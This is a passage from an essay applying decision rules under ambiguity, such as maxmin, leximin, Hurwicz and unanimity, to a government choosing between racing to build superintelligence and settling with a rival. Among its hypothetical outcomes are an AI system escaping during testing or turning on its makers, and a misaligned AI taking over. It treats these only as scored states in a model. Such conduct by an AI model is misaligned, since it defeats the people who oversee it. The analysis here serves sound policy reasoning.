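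The radius can also be replaced with a penalty. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, describe a model by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent in which the chooser considers every prior but adds a charge for those far from the baseline:

V(f) = min over q of [ EU_q(f) + θ × R(q‖p) ]

When θ is large, the rule penalizes priors far from the baseline so heavily that they barely affect the scores, and it comes close to expected utility. At θ = 200, racing scores 75.6 and settling 73.6. At θ = 50, racing scores 58.8 and settling 61.8. The preferred option changes at a θ of about 93. As θ approaches zero, both scores approach 0, but the option with the lower baseline probability of disaster stays ahead. With equal floors, the rule at very small θ therefore gives the same answer as Kavka's rule, without a tie.

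So two governments could share the same baseline probabilities and utilities, be equally cautious, and still choose differently without either making a mistake, because one represents doubt as contamination of the baseline and the other as distance from it.

### When the dangers are linked

The two probabilities, which the advisers have so far treated separately, may be connected. Perhaps one adviser expects a calm decade, with careful developers and a rival content to keep its word, and puts m at 0.20 and b at 0.05. Another expects a tense decade, in which developers hurry and the rival is tempted to cheat, and puts m at 0.40 and b at 0.30. The first two rows below are their priors, and the other rows combine one adviser's m with the other's b.

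| m | b | Racing | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 80 | 85.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 60 | 63 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 80 | 63 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 60 | 85.5 |

Both advisers favor settling, so the unanimity rule selects it. But if an official summarizes their views as two independent ranges, 0.20 to 0.40 for m and 0.05 to 0.30 for b, the set also includes a prior that neither adviser holds, with m at 0.20 and b at 0.30. Racing is better under that prior, so the unanimity rule no longer selects settling.

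Gilboa and Schmeidler deliberately build such combined sets for independent sources of uncertainty. With two sources, the set contains every pairing of a prior for one with a prior for the other, along with all mixtures of these pairings. This is reasonable if the official has grounds for thinking that the dangers are unrelated, but it isn't a safe default for an official who hasn't considered whether they are related.

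Maxmin expected utility gives racing a score of 60 and settling 63 whether the set contains the advisers' two priors or all four. It would give the same scores if the set contained only the last two, where one danger is high whenever the other is low. Racing's score would then come from the prior with m at 0.40 and settling's from the prior with b at 0.30, although nobody believes both numbers at once. A critic could fairly object that the government is comparing racing under one prior with settling under another.

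Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, treats this as normal for rules with several priors. Different options may call for different probabilities, and he counts a prior as plausible if it is the only one that explains someone's choices within some group of options. His example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. A cautious person may act as if blue had a probability of one sixth when considering bets that pay more on blue than on green, and as if green had that probability when considering bets that pay more on green. The person can do both without being confused about the urn, because the risk in each kind of bet is overestimating the color that pays more.

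The link between the dangers does matter if the government can find a compromise worth halfway between racing and settling in every state. Under the last two priors in the table, such a compromise has an expected utility of 71.5 or 72.75, so it scores 71.5 and beats both racing and settling. Under the advisers' own priors it scores only 61.5, less than settling, because both dangers are high together and a compromise can't hedge one against the other. A partial slowdown might be worth less than the average of the two, though, since it might be exposed to both disasters.

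*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of weaker links. Two unknown numbers may each lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2, but they can't differ by more than a fixed amount. Reducing that amount makes the information more precise without narrowing either range.

A government with almost no idea how large either danger was could still have a clear answer if it knew how far apart the two probabilities could be. Suppose m could be anything from 0 to 0.40, but the advisers are sure that m and b are within five percentage points of each other. Racing then has the higher expected utility under every prior. The closest case is m = 0.40 and b = 0.35, where racing is worth 60 and settling 58.5. If the gap could be ten points, the set would include m = 0.40 and b = 0.30, which favors settling, so the priors would no longer all favor racing.

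### What the set stands for

There are so many ways to change the verdict that people may object that the set of priors is arbitrary. Whether that objection is fair depends on what the set is supposed to be, and economists disagree about that.

Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two interpretations of the set of probabilities in their original paper. The set may extend the Bayesian idea of a personal prior to someone who has several, or it may contain the possible distributions in a statistical problem. In the second case, their theorem supports the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of minimizing the worst expected loss, which he thought was generally reasonable when nobody knew the prior. The theorem is compatible with both interpretations, but it derives the set from a person's preferences, and only one set (closed under mixtures) fits them. Gilboa and colleagues later stressed that this set describes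 behavior and need not match any probabilities the person was given.

On this interpretation, a person's preferences determine the set, so calling it arbitrary is a bit like calling their tastes arbitrary. But the set then can't help anyone who doesn't yet know what they prefer. An economist could try to find the highest m in a government's set by asking what guaranteed outcome the government would accept in place of a bet worth 100 if the state keeps control and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer is 60, the highest m is 0.40. But racing is exactly that bet, so to answer, the government must already have decided what racing is worth to it, and the set only restates that decision.

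The economist could avoid the circularity by asking about smaller bets with related risks, such as bets on whether a rival will honor a minor agreement. That would help only to the extent that the small bets involved the same uncertainty.

Sets derived from preferences also mix evidence with temperament, a problem Hill pointed out. In *Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large*, Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2012) say that their set contains the priors that matter for a person's best choices, but they take no position on whether it reflects beliefs, attitudes or both.

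Their 2009 paper shows how a set of priors can mix doubt about the facts with aversion to uncertainty. Ann and Bob are deciding how much to save when the return depends on which of two states occurs. Both think the probability of the first state is either 0.75 or 0.25, with equal confidence in each. They follow a rule that averages over these two possibilities and includes a separate number for aversion to uncertainty, which is 2 for Ann and 3 for Bob. The priors that matter for Ann's choices run from 0.30 to 0.70, and Bob's run from about 0.27 to 0.73. Bob's set is larger only because he is more averse to uncertainty, since he and Ann have the same beliefs about the facts. An outsider who saw only the two sets might conclude that Bob was less well informed.

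Siniscalchi adds to the problem by showing that the same choices can fit different sets of probabilities. Suppose one minister thinks the chance of loss of control is between 0.20 and 0.40 and looks only at the worst case. Another thinks it is between 0.10 and 0.50, and gives three quarters of the weight to the worst case and one quarter to the best. Both value racing at 60 and would agree about every other bet on loss of control, so nobody could tell from their choices which of them had the wider range in mind. Nehring (2016) concludes more generally that formal inference from purely behavioral data can't establish anything beyond behavior.

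Gajdos and colleagues begin at the other end. In their model someone tells the chooser that the true probabilities lie in a certain set, and the chooser decides how cautiously to use this information. Under some further conditions, the score of an option is

(1 − ε) × expected utility at the centre of the set + ε × lowest expected utility in the set

where ε measures the chooser's aversion to imprecise information. When ε is 0 the chooser simply uses the centre, and when ε is 1 this is maxmin expected utility over the whole set. If the set is a line segment, its centre is the midpoint.

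Suppose b is 0.15 and a government learns only that m is between 0.10 and 0.30. Racing is worth 80 at the midpoint of 0.20 and 70 at the top of the range, so it scores 80 − 10ε, against 76.5 for settling. A government with ε below 0.35 races, and a more cautious one settles. If two governments disagree, each can see that the other has the same facts but a different degree of caution.

The lower end of the range now affects the result too. If researchers find that m could be as low as 0, the midpoint falls to 0.15, racing scores 85 − 15ε, and a government settles only once ε reaches about 0.57. This is an advantage over applying maxmin expected utility to the full range, where the finding would have made no difference.

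On this interpretation the charge of arbitrariness is more serious, but people can at least answer it. They can use evidence to argue about the range, and a range that leaves out the truth is wrong. Evidence can't settle ε, but a government could state its ε openly and apply the same one to pandemics and nuclear weapons. It would then have to explain why if it was bold about one danger and timid about another.

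The range of probabilities is hard to establish. Gajdos and colleagues don't offer a theory of where it comes from. For balls in an urn none is needed, because the experimenter knows what they put in, but no one has that kind of knowledge about loss of control or betrayal. Gilboa and colleagues concede that even "hard evidence" is partly subjective, and compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in a statistical test. A demanding standard for excluding a probability might leave the maximum value of m at 0.40, and a more relaxed one might lower it to 0.30. With b fixed at 0.30, maxmin expected utility would then favor settling under the demanding standard, by 63 to 60, and racing under the relaxed one, by 70 to 63.

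## Tie-breakers tested on the same decision

A government that can't narrow its range of probabilities could keep its worst-case rule and add a tie-breaker, a second rule for when racing and settling rank equally. Decision theorists have proposed many, mostly in abstract work on choice under ignorance. Different tie-breakers lead to different choices between racing and settling, and some lead to a different choice when the same decision is described in more detail.

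The running example is a fair test as long as both disasters are worth 0, because maximin then ranks racing and settling equally.

### Comparing the next-worst outcomes

The obvious way to break a tie between worst cases is to look at the next-worst outcomes. A rule called leximin does this. As Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) explain in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, the chooser first compares the options' worst outcomes. If these are equal, the chooser prefers the option that has them in fewer states. If the number of states is also equal, the chooser moves up to the next-worst level.

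Racing and settling each yield 0 in two states, so leximin compares their next-worst outcomes, 100 for racing and 90 for settling, and picks racing. It needs only the order of the outcomes, not their probabilities. Blume and colleagues find this attractive because economists usually measure utility by asking how people choose between gambles with known odds, which is a strange foundation for a theory that doesn't use odds.

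A problem arises when the government describes the outcomes more finely. A country can lose the race without anyone losing control of AI, and a rival can cheat on a settlement and do only limited damage. Suppose a lost race is worth 20 and a partial breach is worth 60. Racing can now end at 0, 20 or 100 and settling at 0, 60 or 90, which makes nine states if every combination is possible. Each option yields 0 in three of them, so leximin compares the next-worst outcomes, 20 and 60, and picks settling. The 100 and the 90 no longer affect the choice.

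More detail can push leximin in the wrong direction, which is a problem for a defender who says the government should simply use the longer description because it is more accurate. With four states, leximin picks racing. Suppose the advisers then notice that a settlement might also end in a war over a secret project, which they value at 5. This is bad news for settling, yet it makes leximin switch to settling. There are now six states, because racing can succeed or fail alongside each of three outcomes for the settlement, and racing yields 0 in three of the six while settling yields 0 in only two.

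Leximin is also as sensitive as maximin to tiny differences between the worst outcomes, so raising the value of betrayal from 0 to 0.01 is enough to make it pick settling.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, identifies conditions on a person's choices that lead to leximin. The person ranks options consistently and never picks one that is worse in some state and better in none. The names of the states don't matter, nor do states in which all the options do equally well, and only the order of the outcomes counts. If there are enough different levels of outcome, the only rules that satisfy these conditions are leximin and its optimistic mirror image, which starts from the best outcome and works down. Adding the mild condition that the person doesn't always choose as if the best will happen leaves only leximin.

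A government might well object to the condition about order. If only the order counts, a difference of 0.01 matters as much as a difference of 50, but most people care whether an outcome is slightly or vastly better.

### The protective criterion

The protective criterion, another refinement of maximin, ignores every state in which two options yield the same outcome and compares their worst outcomes in the remaining states. It does not count states. Barberà and Jackson (1988) compared it with leximin in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*. In an example from Blume and colleagues, one act yields 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four states and another yields 30, 40, 10 and 70. Maximin ties them at 10. Without the first and third states, where the acts match, their worst outcomes are 50 and 40, so the protective criterion favors the first act.

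Racing and settling have the same outcome only when control fails and the rival betrays, where both yield 0. Without that state, racing still yields 0 if control fails and the rival complies, and settling still yields 0 if control holds and the rival betrays. Their worst outcomes are therefore tied, and the criterion gives no verdict. Adding the lost race and the partial breach doesn't break the tie, because each option still has a disaster that the other avoids.

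It would favor racing, by 100 to 90, if the two dangers always occurred together, because only two states would then be possible, one good for both options and one disastrous for both. But a worst-case rule isn't needed to choose between options that are certain to fail in the same circumstances.

*Protective Behavior in Games* (Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen, 1996) uses a version that compares the sets of states in which each option does worst. An option is better if its worst states are only some of the other's. Here neither set contains the other, so the options are incomparable. The paper also proves that if a player may choose at random and judges a lottery by its average payoff in each state, a lottery over two incomparable options beats both.

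Tossing a fair coin between racing and settling has an average payoff of 95 if both would succeed, 50 if only racing would, 45 if only settling would, and 0 if both would fail. The coin toss is therefore worth 0 in only one state, compared with two for either option alone. Racing with probability 9/19, or about 47%, and otherwise settling gives the highest guaranteed average outside the state where both fail, at least about 47.

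Randomizing makes sense for a poker player, who has to stay unpredictable and will play many hands. It is much less convincing for a government that tosses a coin once to choose between racing and settling. After the toss, the government faces the same possible disaster as if it had chosen that option directly.

### Equal probabilities

Someone who has no idea which state is more likely could apply the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all states as equally likely, and then maximize expected utility. With four states, racing has an expected utility of 50 and settling has 45.

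Maskin's conditions for equal probabilities are close to those for leximin. Both rules require consistent ranking, never choosing a dominated option, and ignoring the names of states and any states where the options do equally well. Leximin also requires that only order matters. Equal probabilities instead require continuity, which rules out leximin's sudden jump when the value of settling under betrayal rises from 0 to 0.01. Under equal probabilities, that change raises settling's score from 45 to 45.005.

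The familiar objection is that the answer depends on how many states someone lists. Suppose an adviser splits loss of control into two states, one in which a system escapes during testing and another in which it turns on its makers after release. Racing now succeeds in only two of six equally likely states, and its score falls to about 33. If another adviser instead distinguishes two ways for the rival to cheat, settling's score falls to 30. The scores change even though each adviser has only divided an existing danger in two.

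| Description of the decision | Leximin | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The original four states | Race | Race, 50 to 45 |
| Two ways of losing control | Settle | Settle, 45 to 33 |
| Two ways for the rival to betray | Race | Race, 50 to 30 |
| A settlement may also end in a war worth 5 | Settle | Race, 50 to 32 |
| A lost race worth 20 and a partial breach worth 60 | Settle | Settle, 50 to 40 |

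Leximin has the same weakness because it counts states. Maskin shows that splitting a state can't change leximin's ranking of two options that have no outcome in common, because the lowest outcome then belongs to only one of them and the chooser doesn't have to count states. Racing and settling share the outcome 0, so this result doesn't apply to them.

A technical expert is likely to list many ways of losing control, and a diplomat many ways of cheating. Under either rule, the longer list of disasters tends to decide the outcome, so each has a reason to add more.

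### Why only the extremes may count

In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) wanted a rule that doesn't assume a fixed list of states. They started from reasonable conditions and concluded that only an option's best and worst outcomes can matter under complete ignorance.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, sketches a simplified proof. The proof assumes that the chooser's preferences are consistent, that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, that relabeling the states doesn't change the preferences, and that merging two states doesn't change them either if each option has the same outcome in both.

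In an example with three states, one option yields 0, 0 and 100, and another yields 100, 100 and 0. Each option's outcome is the same in the first two states, so the chooser can merge those states and compare 0 and 100 with 100 and 0. These differ only in how the states are labeled, so the chooser is indifferent between the two options. Relabeling the states also turns 100, 100 and 0 into 0, 100 and 100, so 0, 0 and 100 is exactly as good as 0, 100 and 100. An option that yields 0, 60 and 100 lies between them, so it is equally good, and the middle outcome doesn't affect the ranking.

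This is hard to accept, because an option worth 0, 100 and 100 in the three states is never worse than one worth 0, 0 and 100, and in one state it is far better. If the chooser also insists on preferring any option that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, the conditions contradict each other. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson reached the same result by a slightly different route and presents it as an impossibility theorem.

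Leximin and equal probabilities both rank an option higher if it is better in some states and worse in none, but their rankings depend on how someone divides up the states. Maximin doesn't depend on that division, but it ranks the two options equally. No tie-breaker that ranks options consistently and treats the states alike can avoid both problems. A government that knows something about the probabilities can avoid them, because it has a reason to treat the states differently, but it can then no longer claim complete ignorance.

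### Weighing the worst against the best

Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, had proposed a rule of the permitted kind in 1951. The chooser picks a weight w between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome and scores each option as

w × worst outcome + (1 − w) × best outcome

A weight of 1 gives maximin, and a weight of 0 gives the best-case rule that Sunstein suggested for options with similar downsides.

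With weight w on the worst case, racing scores 100(1 − w) and settling scores 90(1 − w), so racing scores higher at every weight below 1. At w = 0.99, for example, racing scores 1.0 and settling scores 0.9. The choice is the same under all five descriptions in the table because racing's outcomes always range from 0 to 100 and settling's from 0 to 90.

That stability requires ignoring middling outcomes, such as a partial breach worth 60 or a lost race worth 20. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), the sequel to the M-Phi post, gives these outcomes weight too. If the worst outcome is 0 for both options, a rule like this picks settling in the nine-state version whenever the middle outcome has more than a quarter of the weight of the best one. But by Arrow and Hurwicz's result, the rule must break one of their conditions, and the way people divide up the outcomes matters again.

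Hurwicz's idea works better when the government has ranges of probabilities. It can then average an option's lowest and highest expected utility in place of its worst and best outcomes. Take the earlier range for loss of control, with m from 0.05 to 0.40, and the narrower one for betrayal, with b from 0.10 to 0.30. Racing has an expected utility between 60 and 95, and settling between 63 and 81:

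Racing: 60w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 35w

Settling: 63w + 81(1 − w) = 81 − 18w

Settling scores higher only if w, the weight given to the worst case, is more than 14/17, or about 0.82. A government that sets w at 0.75 therefore races, while one that sets it at 0.9 settles.

With these ranges, then, even a fairly pessimistic government would race, although maxmin expected utility favors settling by 63 to 60. But evidence about either end of a range can move the threshold. If intelligence about the rival shows that b could be as low as 0.05, the best case for settling rises to 85.5 and the threshold falls to 0.76. If research instead shows that m is at least 0.15, the threshold falls to 0.57.

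The weight is harder to defend. At a weight of 0.80, racing leads 67 to 66.6, but at 0.85, settling leads 65.7 to 65.25. Nobody knows their own pessimism to within the five percentage points that change the result. A government could at least fix the weight before it looks at the AI decision, so that nobody can choose a weight to get the answer they want.

Minimax regret also favors racing. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explains the rule as picking the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available payoff in each state. That maximum is 90 for racing and 100 for settling.

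### Breaking the tie with some probabilities

Some rules use probabilities only after the worst cases tie. Blume and colleagues describe one from Itzhak Gilboa that applies maximin first and then a combination of maximin and expected utility. At m = 0.20 and b = 0.15 it picks racing, because the worst cases are equal and racing has the higher expected utility (80 against 76.5). The rule is reasonable for someone who has some confidence in these figures, but not for someone who adopted maximin because they seemed worthless.

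David Kelsey's lex-likelihood rule only requires the government to rank the states by likelihood. The government compares the options in the most likely state, and moves to the next most likely only if they are equal there. With the same probabilities, the most likely state by far is the one in which control would hold and the rival would comply, at 68% if the two dangers are independent. Racing scores 100 in that state and settling scores 90, so the government chooses racing without considering the states in which a disaster could happen.

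That is a very odd result for a cautious government. Under this rule, it would race for the extra 10 points even if loss of control had a 45% chance, as long as the most likely state was still one where control would succeed and the rival would comply. If the most likely state were one where control would fail and the rival would comply, the rule would favor settling just as decisively.

### Staying with the present course

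A chooser who finds two options incomparable could stick with the status quo. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley drops the requirement that people can compare every pair of options and adds an inertia assumption that a person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Preference here follows the unanimity rule.

The divided advisers value settling at 76.5 and racing at either 80 or 70. If the government is already racing, it keeps racing unless a successful settlement is worth more than about 94. If it is already holding back, it continues to do so unless a successful race is worth more than about 109. Until one of those thresholds is crossed, the same government with the same beliefs races or settles depending on where it started.

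It isn't obvious which option counts as the status quo. No law was slowing the companies at the end of 2026, so a government that did nothing would be allowing a race. If that makes racing the status quo, supporters of a settlement have to convince even people who are optimistic about controlling AI. But no government had yet built superintelligence, and a crash program to build it would be a very large departure from the way people live now. If racing is the departure, its supporters have to convince the pessimists.

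Each side can define the status quo to match its own preference. Supporters of racing can define it as what people are doing now, which is racing, while supporters of restraint can define it as the current state of the world, which has no superintelligence and will stay that way only through restraint.

Inertia also favors whoever moves first. A government that signed a settlement in a hopeful year would stay in it later, even if its beliefs had changed and it would no longer sign. Treaties work partly because governments behave this way. But inertia would also protect a race that a company or ministry had quietly started.

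Bewley's published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), treats the rationality of inertia as its central problem. There are good reasons for inertia in ordinary business. For example, an investor who turns down a deal she can't evaluate keeps what she has. This reason doesn't apply to a government that is already racing or has already settled, because staying on either course can end at 0.

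### Keeping options open

People often appeal to reversibility when they can't weigh two dangers. They argue that a state that settles can later leave the agreement and race, while a state that loses control of its AI can't undo the loss. They conclude that a state should settle first and use the time to learn.

To see how much this is worth, suppose that researchers need a few years to find out for certain whether racing would be safe. Suppose also that the whole 15% risk of betrayal falls in those years, and that the state could still race on the same terms afterwards. If the settlement survives, there is an 80% chance of good news, in which case the state races and gets 100. Otherwise it stays in the settlement and gets 90. The plan is worth

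0.85 × (0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 90) = 83.3

This beats both racing immediately (80) and settling permanently (76.5). Economists call the extra 6.8 points the value of waiting. The gain comes entirely from being able to act on what the researchers find, so it would disappear if the state learned nothing or were unwilling to leave the settlement.

Supporters of racing reply that a lead doesn't last. If a settlement lets the rival catch up, racing later will be worth less than racing now. In this example, waiting beats racing at once only if the later race is worth more than about 95. If it is worth 90 or less, the state would have no reason to leave the settlement, so waiting is worth no more than settling permanently.

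They can also argue that racing is reversible, because a state can stop at any point until it has built something dangerous. Suppose the state has an even chance of noticing in time that it would lose control and, if it does notice, can get a settlement as good as the one it passed up. Racing is then worth 80 + 0.20 × 0.5 × 76.5, or about 87.7, which is better than waiting.

The answer here depends on whether a racing state could notice the danger and stop, and there are good reasons to doubt both. Racing leaves less time for tests. A state close to winning will be reluctant to offer to settle, and a rival that has fallen behind may not trust the offer. But a state that settles also has to leave the settlement at the right time, and by then its best researchers may have moved on, and it may lose allies by breaking the treaty.

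The case for waiting is stronger early on, when nobody is close to building advanced AI and a few years of research might change what people believe about control. It weakens as the rival gets closer to being able to build advanced AI alone, because a betrayal would then succeed more quickly and a lost lead would be harder to recover. A government using this argument would need to know roughly how close its rival is.

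None of this breaks the tie under maximin. The rival can still betray the state while the state waits, so the worst outcome is still 0. The worst outcome is also 0 if the state races and hopes to stop in time.

Reversibility may matter more for comparing the disasters than for comparing the options. Foreign domination can end, and people might eventually recover from it, whereas extinction is permanent. If this is right, betrayal should score slightly above 0, and maximin would favor settling outright, unless a rival that cheats might also lose control of its own AI.

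### Should the prize decide?

In the original four-state version, most of these rules favor racing because its best payoff is 100 and settling's is 90. Both options have a worst payoff of 0 and end in disaster in the same number of states, so the best payoff is the only difference that can affect these rules' rankings. Leximin compares 100 with 90 after the zeros cancel. Hurwicz's rule multiplies both numbers by the same weight, and assigning equal probabilities to the states halves both.

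If a guaranteed share of the benefits were worth as much as dominance, all of these rules would rank racing and settling equally, and if it were worth more, they would all pick settling. The choice therefore depends on whose values are used, because a guaranteed share could easily be worth more than dominance to someone who isn't in charge, such as a citizen of a third country or a citizen of the winning country who distrusts its leaders.

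Whether someone drawn to worst-case reasoning should accept this tie-breaker depends on why they are drawn to it. Someone who simply distrusts probabilities has some reason to accept it. They don't object to considering good outcomes, and if the worst outcomes really are equal, a slightly better best outcome is a reason to choose racing, though a small one. But they have to be sure that winning is better than sharing. If they are no more certain of that than they are of the probabilities, the tie-breaker gives them no firm basis for choosing.

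Someone who follows Gardiner cares relatively little about gains above the floor. For them, 100 and 90 are nearly the same, and it would be strange to let the difference settle whether to race. Even a trivial reason is enough to break a tie if the options are equal in everything more important, but a tie under maximin doesn't establish that, because maximin ignores how likely each disaster is.

Someone who wants above all to avoid a catastrophe has the least reason to accept it. Such a person cares how likely each catastrophe is, and would do better to minimize the probability of disaster and let the prize decide only if those probabilities are equal. Blume and colleagues describe a rule of this kind from the economist John Chipman, for investors who want first to avoid bankruptcy and only then to get rich. Like Kavka's rule, it picks settling at m = 0.20 and b = 0.15 and requires a judgment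 about which disaster is more likely, but at least that judgment concerns what this person fears.

Being cautious about which rule to use doesn't break the tie either. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, models someone who is unsure how to complete an incomplete ranking and considers several rules for doing so. If that person is pessimistic about how much weight each rule deserves, and thinks the most cautious one might deserve all of it, they end up following maxmin expected utility. With no information about the probabilities, maxmin expected utility leaves the options tied again.

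## Pausing AI: can the options be compared at all?

A tie-breaker is useful only if the options are tied. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that many large-scale strategies are incomparable rather than tied, and one of his examples is whether to pause AI. He writes for impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good for everyone their choices affect, however far away or far in the future. His example matches the choice between racing and settling if pausing counts as settling and continuing counts as racing, although a pause need not involve sharing benefits.

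### Would a pause help or backfire?

In the post *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni imagines someone deciding whether to work on pausing AI. A pause might let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. But it might come too early, while AI systems are still too different from the dangerous ones for researchers to learn much. Computing power and better algorithms might accumulate during the pause. Careful developers might obey it while reckless ones carry on.

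After a lot of thought, this person can't say whether a pause is more likely to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe or increase it. The two cases don't seem equally strong either. If forced to guess, they would say "reduce", but the guess feels arbitrary. DiGiovanni offers this as an illustration and says he isn't confident that beliefs about a pause should be this indeterminate.

In a series of posts from 2025, DiGiovanni explains why such guesses might be arbitrary. People choosing between large strategies have never thought of some of the consequences. They understand other consequences only as crude categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover futures of very different value. Two people could fill in the missing detail differently without either making a mistake. He therefore represents beliefs with a set of priors and compares strategies by the unanimity rule,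 which he calls maximality.

A rough calculation by DiGiovanni shows how easily unanimity fails. It considers research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems in check even if their aims are bad. He assumes the research makes it two percentage points less likely that such a system takes over the future and one point more likely that well-meaning people end up in charge, with nearly all the rest going to outcomes worth 0. He values the future under the AI at 0.7. If the future under those people is worth 2, the research does good on balance (+0.0058), but if it is worth 0.2, the research does harm (−0.0122). He calls the inputs wild guesses.

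So a project could prevent loss of control and still look harmful under some priors. That can't happen in the running example, where loss of control is always worth 0. Most governments would refuse to consider a prior on which an AI takeover is better than human rule, but an altruist with no special loyalty to humans might have to.

The argument depends heavily on which priors go into the set. In *AMA*, a question session from July 2026, someone asked DiGiovanni whether the set should contain every prior that the evidence doesn't exclude, or only those that people have a positive reason to take seriously. He said neither was quite right, and advised setting probabilities much as a Bayesian would, but including all the candidate priors wherever choosing just one seems arbitrary.

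That doesn't make every probability vague. Suppose someone tosses a coin with a grey side and a black side, drawn from an urn where each coin that favors grey is matched by one that favors black by the same amount. DiGiovanni agrees that the chance of grey is exactly one half, because the possibilities are symmetric. He thinks unforeseen consequences lack this symmetry. But "seems arbitrary" is an easy test to pass, and someone who applies it generously will get a set so wide that unanimity almost never gives an answer.

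His argument also has less force for a government than for an impartial altruist. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options when their goals are local. For example, no plausible prior makes it safer to wander blindly into the road than to stay on the sidewalk. A government that cares mainly about its own citizens over the next few decades has a much narrower goal than improving the whole future. It could still be unable to compare its options, though, because superintelligence would be unlike anything it has dealt with before, and its probability ranges for loss of control and betrayal may be too wide.

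### Adding a small benefit

Adding a small benefit to one of two options can show whether they are tied or incomparable. Suppose the settlement comes with a trade deal worth 1 in every state, even if the rival breaks the rest of the settlement. As before, loss of control (m) ranges from 0.05 to 0.40 and betrayal (b) from 0.10 to 0.50.

| Rule | Racing | Settling | Settling with the deal | Effect of the deal |
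|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 1 | Settling wins |
| Expected utility at m = 0.235, b = 0.15 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 | Settling wins |
| Unanimity over the ranges | 60 to 95 | 45 to 81 | 46 to 82 | Still incomparable |

Under the unanimity rule, every prior favors settling only if the deal is worth more than 50. If settling brings a loss instead, every prior favors racing only if that loss exceeds 21. Between those limits, the options are incomparable.

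DiGiovanni makes the same point with an open letter calling for a pause. Someone who can't tell whether a pause would help learns that the number of signatures has grown from nearly 34,000 to 40,000. If the arguments had been exactly balanced, the extra signatures should lead this person to favor a pause. DiGiovanni doubts that they should do so if the person had no idea which side the arguments favored. The signatures still make every prior in the set a little more favorable to a pause, but under some of them a pause still looks worse than no pause.

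Suppose researchers show that m is at most 0.30. Racing is then worth between 70 and 95 and settling between 45 and 81, so the options are still incomparable. DiGiovanni calls research futile if it resolves only the tractable questions while the verdict still depends on the others. This seems too harsh if later studies could narrow the remaining ranges, because several studies together might make the options comparable even if no single study could.

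A government that confuses incomparability with a tie can also harm itself. Suppose it gives up the settlement with the trade deal to race, and later gives up racing for a settlement without the deal. The unanimity rule permits both moves, but the government ends up with an option that is worse under every prior than the one it started with. To avoid this, it has to remember what it has already given up or, as Bewley proposed, stay on its present course unless it finds something better.

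### Comparing the worst cases of a pause

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a 2026 reply, objects that the unanimity rule is DiGiovanni's choice and that the uncertainty doesn't require it. It proposes comparing options by the severity of their worst cases. A patient who takes a medicine might at worst face a long and painful hospital stay, while a patient who refuses it might die. Counting the bad outcomes could favor refusing, since only one thing can go wrong, but comparing their severity favors taking the medicine. Because the proposal considers only severity, it avoids leximin's trouble with counting states.

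The essay then applies its question to AI. If developers don't pause, the worst case is that they build and deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. If they do pause, reckless developers may build such a system anyway, and careful ones may release everything they have held back as soon as the pause ends. The essay treats these outcomes as equally severe and the two options as tied.

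It also wrongly describes DiGiovanni's result as a tie, when he says the options are incomparable. Its own tie is only rough. Nobody has measured the two catastrophes and found them exactly equal, so it isn't clear that a small benefit, such as a trade deal, should decide between them. If it shouldn't, the worst cases are incomparable too, and the new question raises the same problem as the old one.

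The essay suggests improving each worst case until further effort stops helping, then comparing the worst cases that remain, but it doesn't claim to break the tie. Developers who continue could use testing, monitoring and staged release. Those who pause could use the time to develop safety tools and negotiate agreements and rules. The essay asks people in the industry how much these measures could achieve.

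Most of the measures would make a catastrophe less likely but no less severe, so they count for no more under a strict worst-case rule than imperfect inspections did. Staged release is more promising because an early failure might be small enough to contain, but the worst case also includes containment failing.

The two options can also share measures. Developers can test their systems during a pause, and governments can agree on safety rules without one. A measure that helps both options equally gives no reason to choose one over the other. If people work harder on the option they already prefer, they will find more ways to improve it.

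The proposal works better with maxmin expected utility, which does count reductions in the highest reasonable probability of disaster. With the ranges in the table, racing scores 60 and settling scores 45. Suppose the best available safety work would lower the top of m's range from 0.40 to 0.35, and the best available inspections would lower the top of b's from 0.50 to 0.25. Racing would then score 65 and settling 67.5, so the government should settle and pay for the inspections.

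But people who trust engineers more than diplomats will expect more from the safety work, and people who trust diplomats more will expect more from the inspections, so the proposal partly restates their disagreement. It does give them something more specific to investigate, since inspectors can run trials and developers can test containment on weaker systems. These tests wouldn't fully show how well inspections would work against a determined rival, or containment against a superintelligent system.

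### What people can prove and what they must choose

Gilboa and colleagues, who paired the unanimity rule with maxmin expected utility, compare "being able to convince" to having a proof whose premises are accepted facts and principles of reasoning. Objective rationality, their term for what a person can prove to others, applies to one choice at a time. Subjective rationality concerns all of a person's preferences together, and requires that nobody can use them to show that she is wrong.

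In one of their examples, a person has to bet on one of two states and knows nothing about which is more likely. She can't prove that either bet is at least as good as the other, so the two are incomparable. Because she has to choose, she treats them as tied, but she may have to abandon that judgment if she learns more.

Their theorem imposes some of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions on both kinds of ranking. The provable ranking must also satisfy the full independence axiom. It must rank any two sure things, but it need not rank every pair of uncertain options. The ranking used for the final choice must cover every pair, but it only has to satisfy certainty-independence, a weaker version of the independence axiom.

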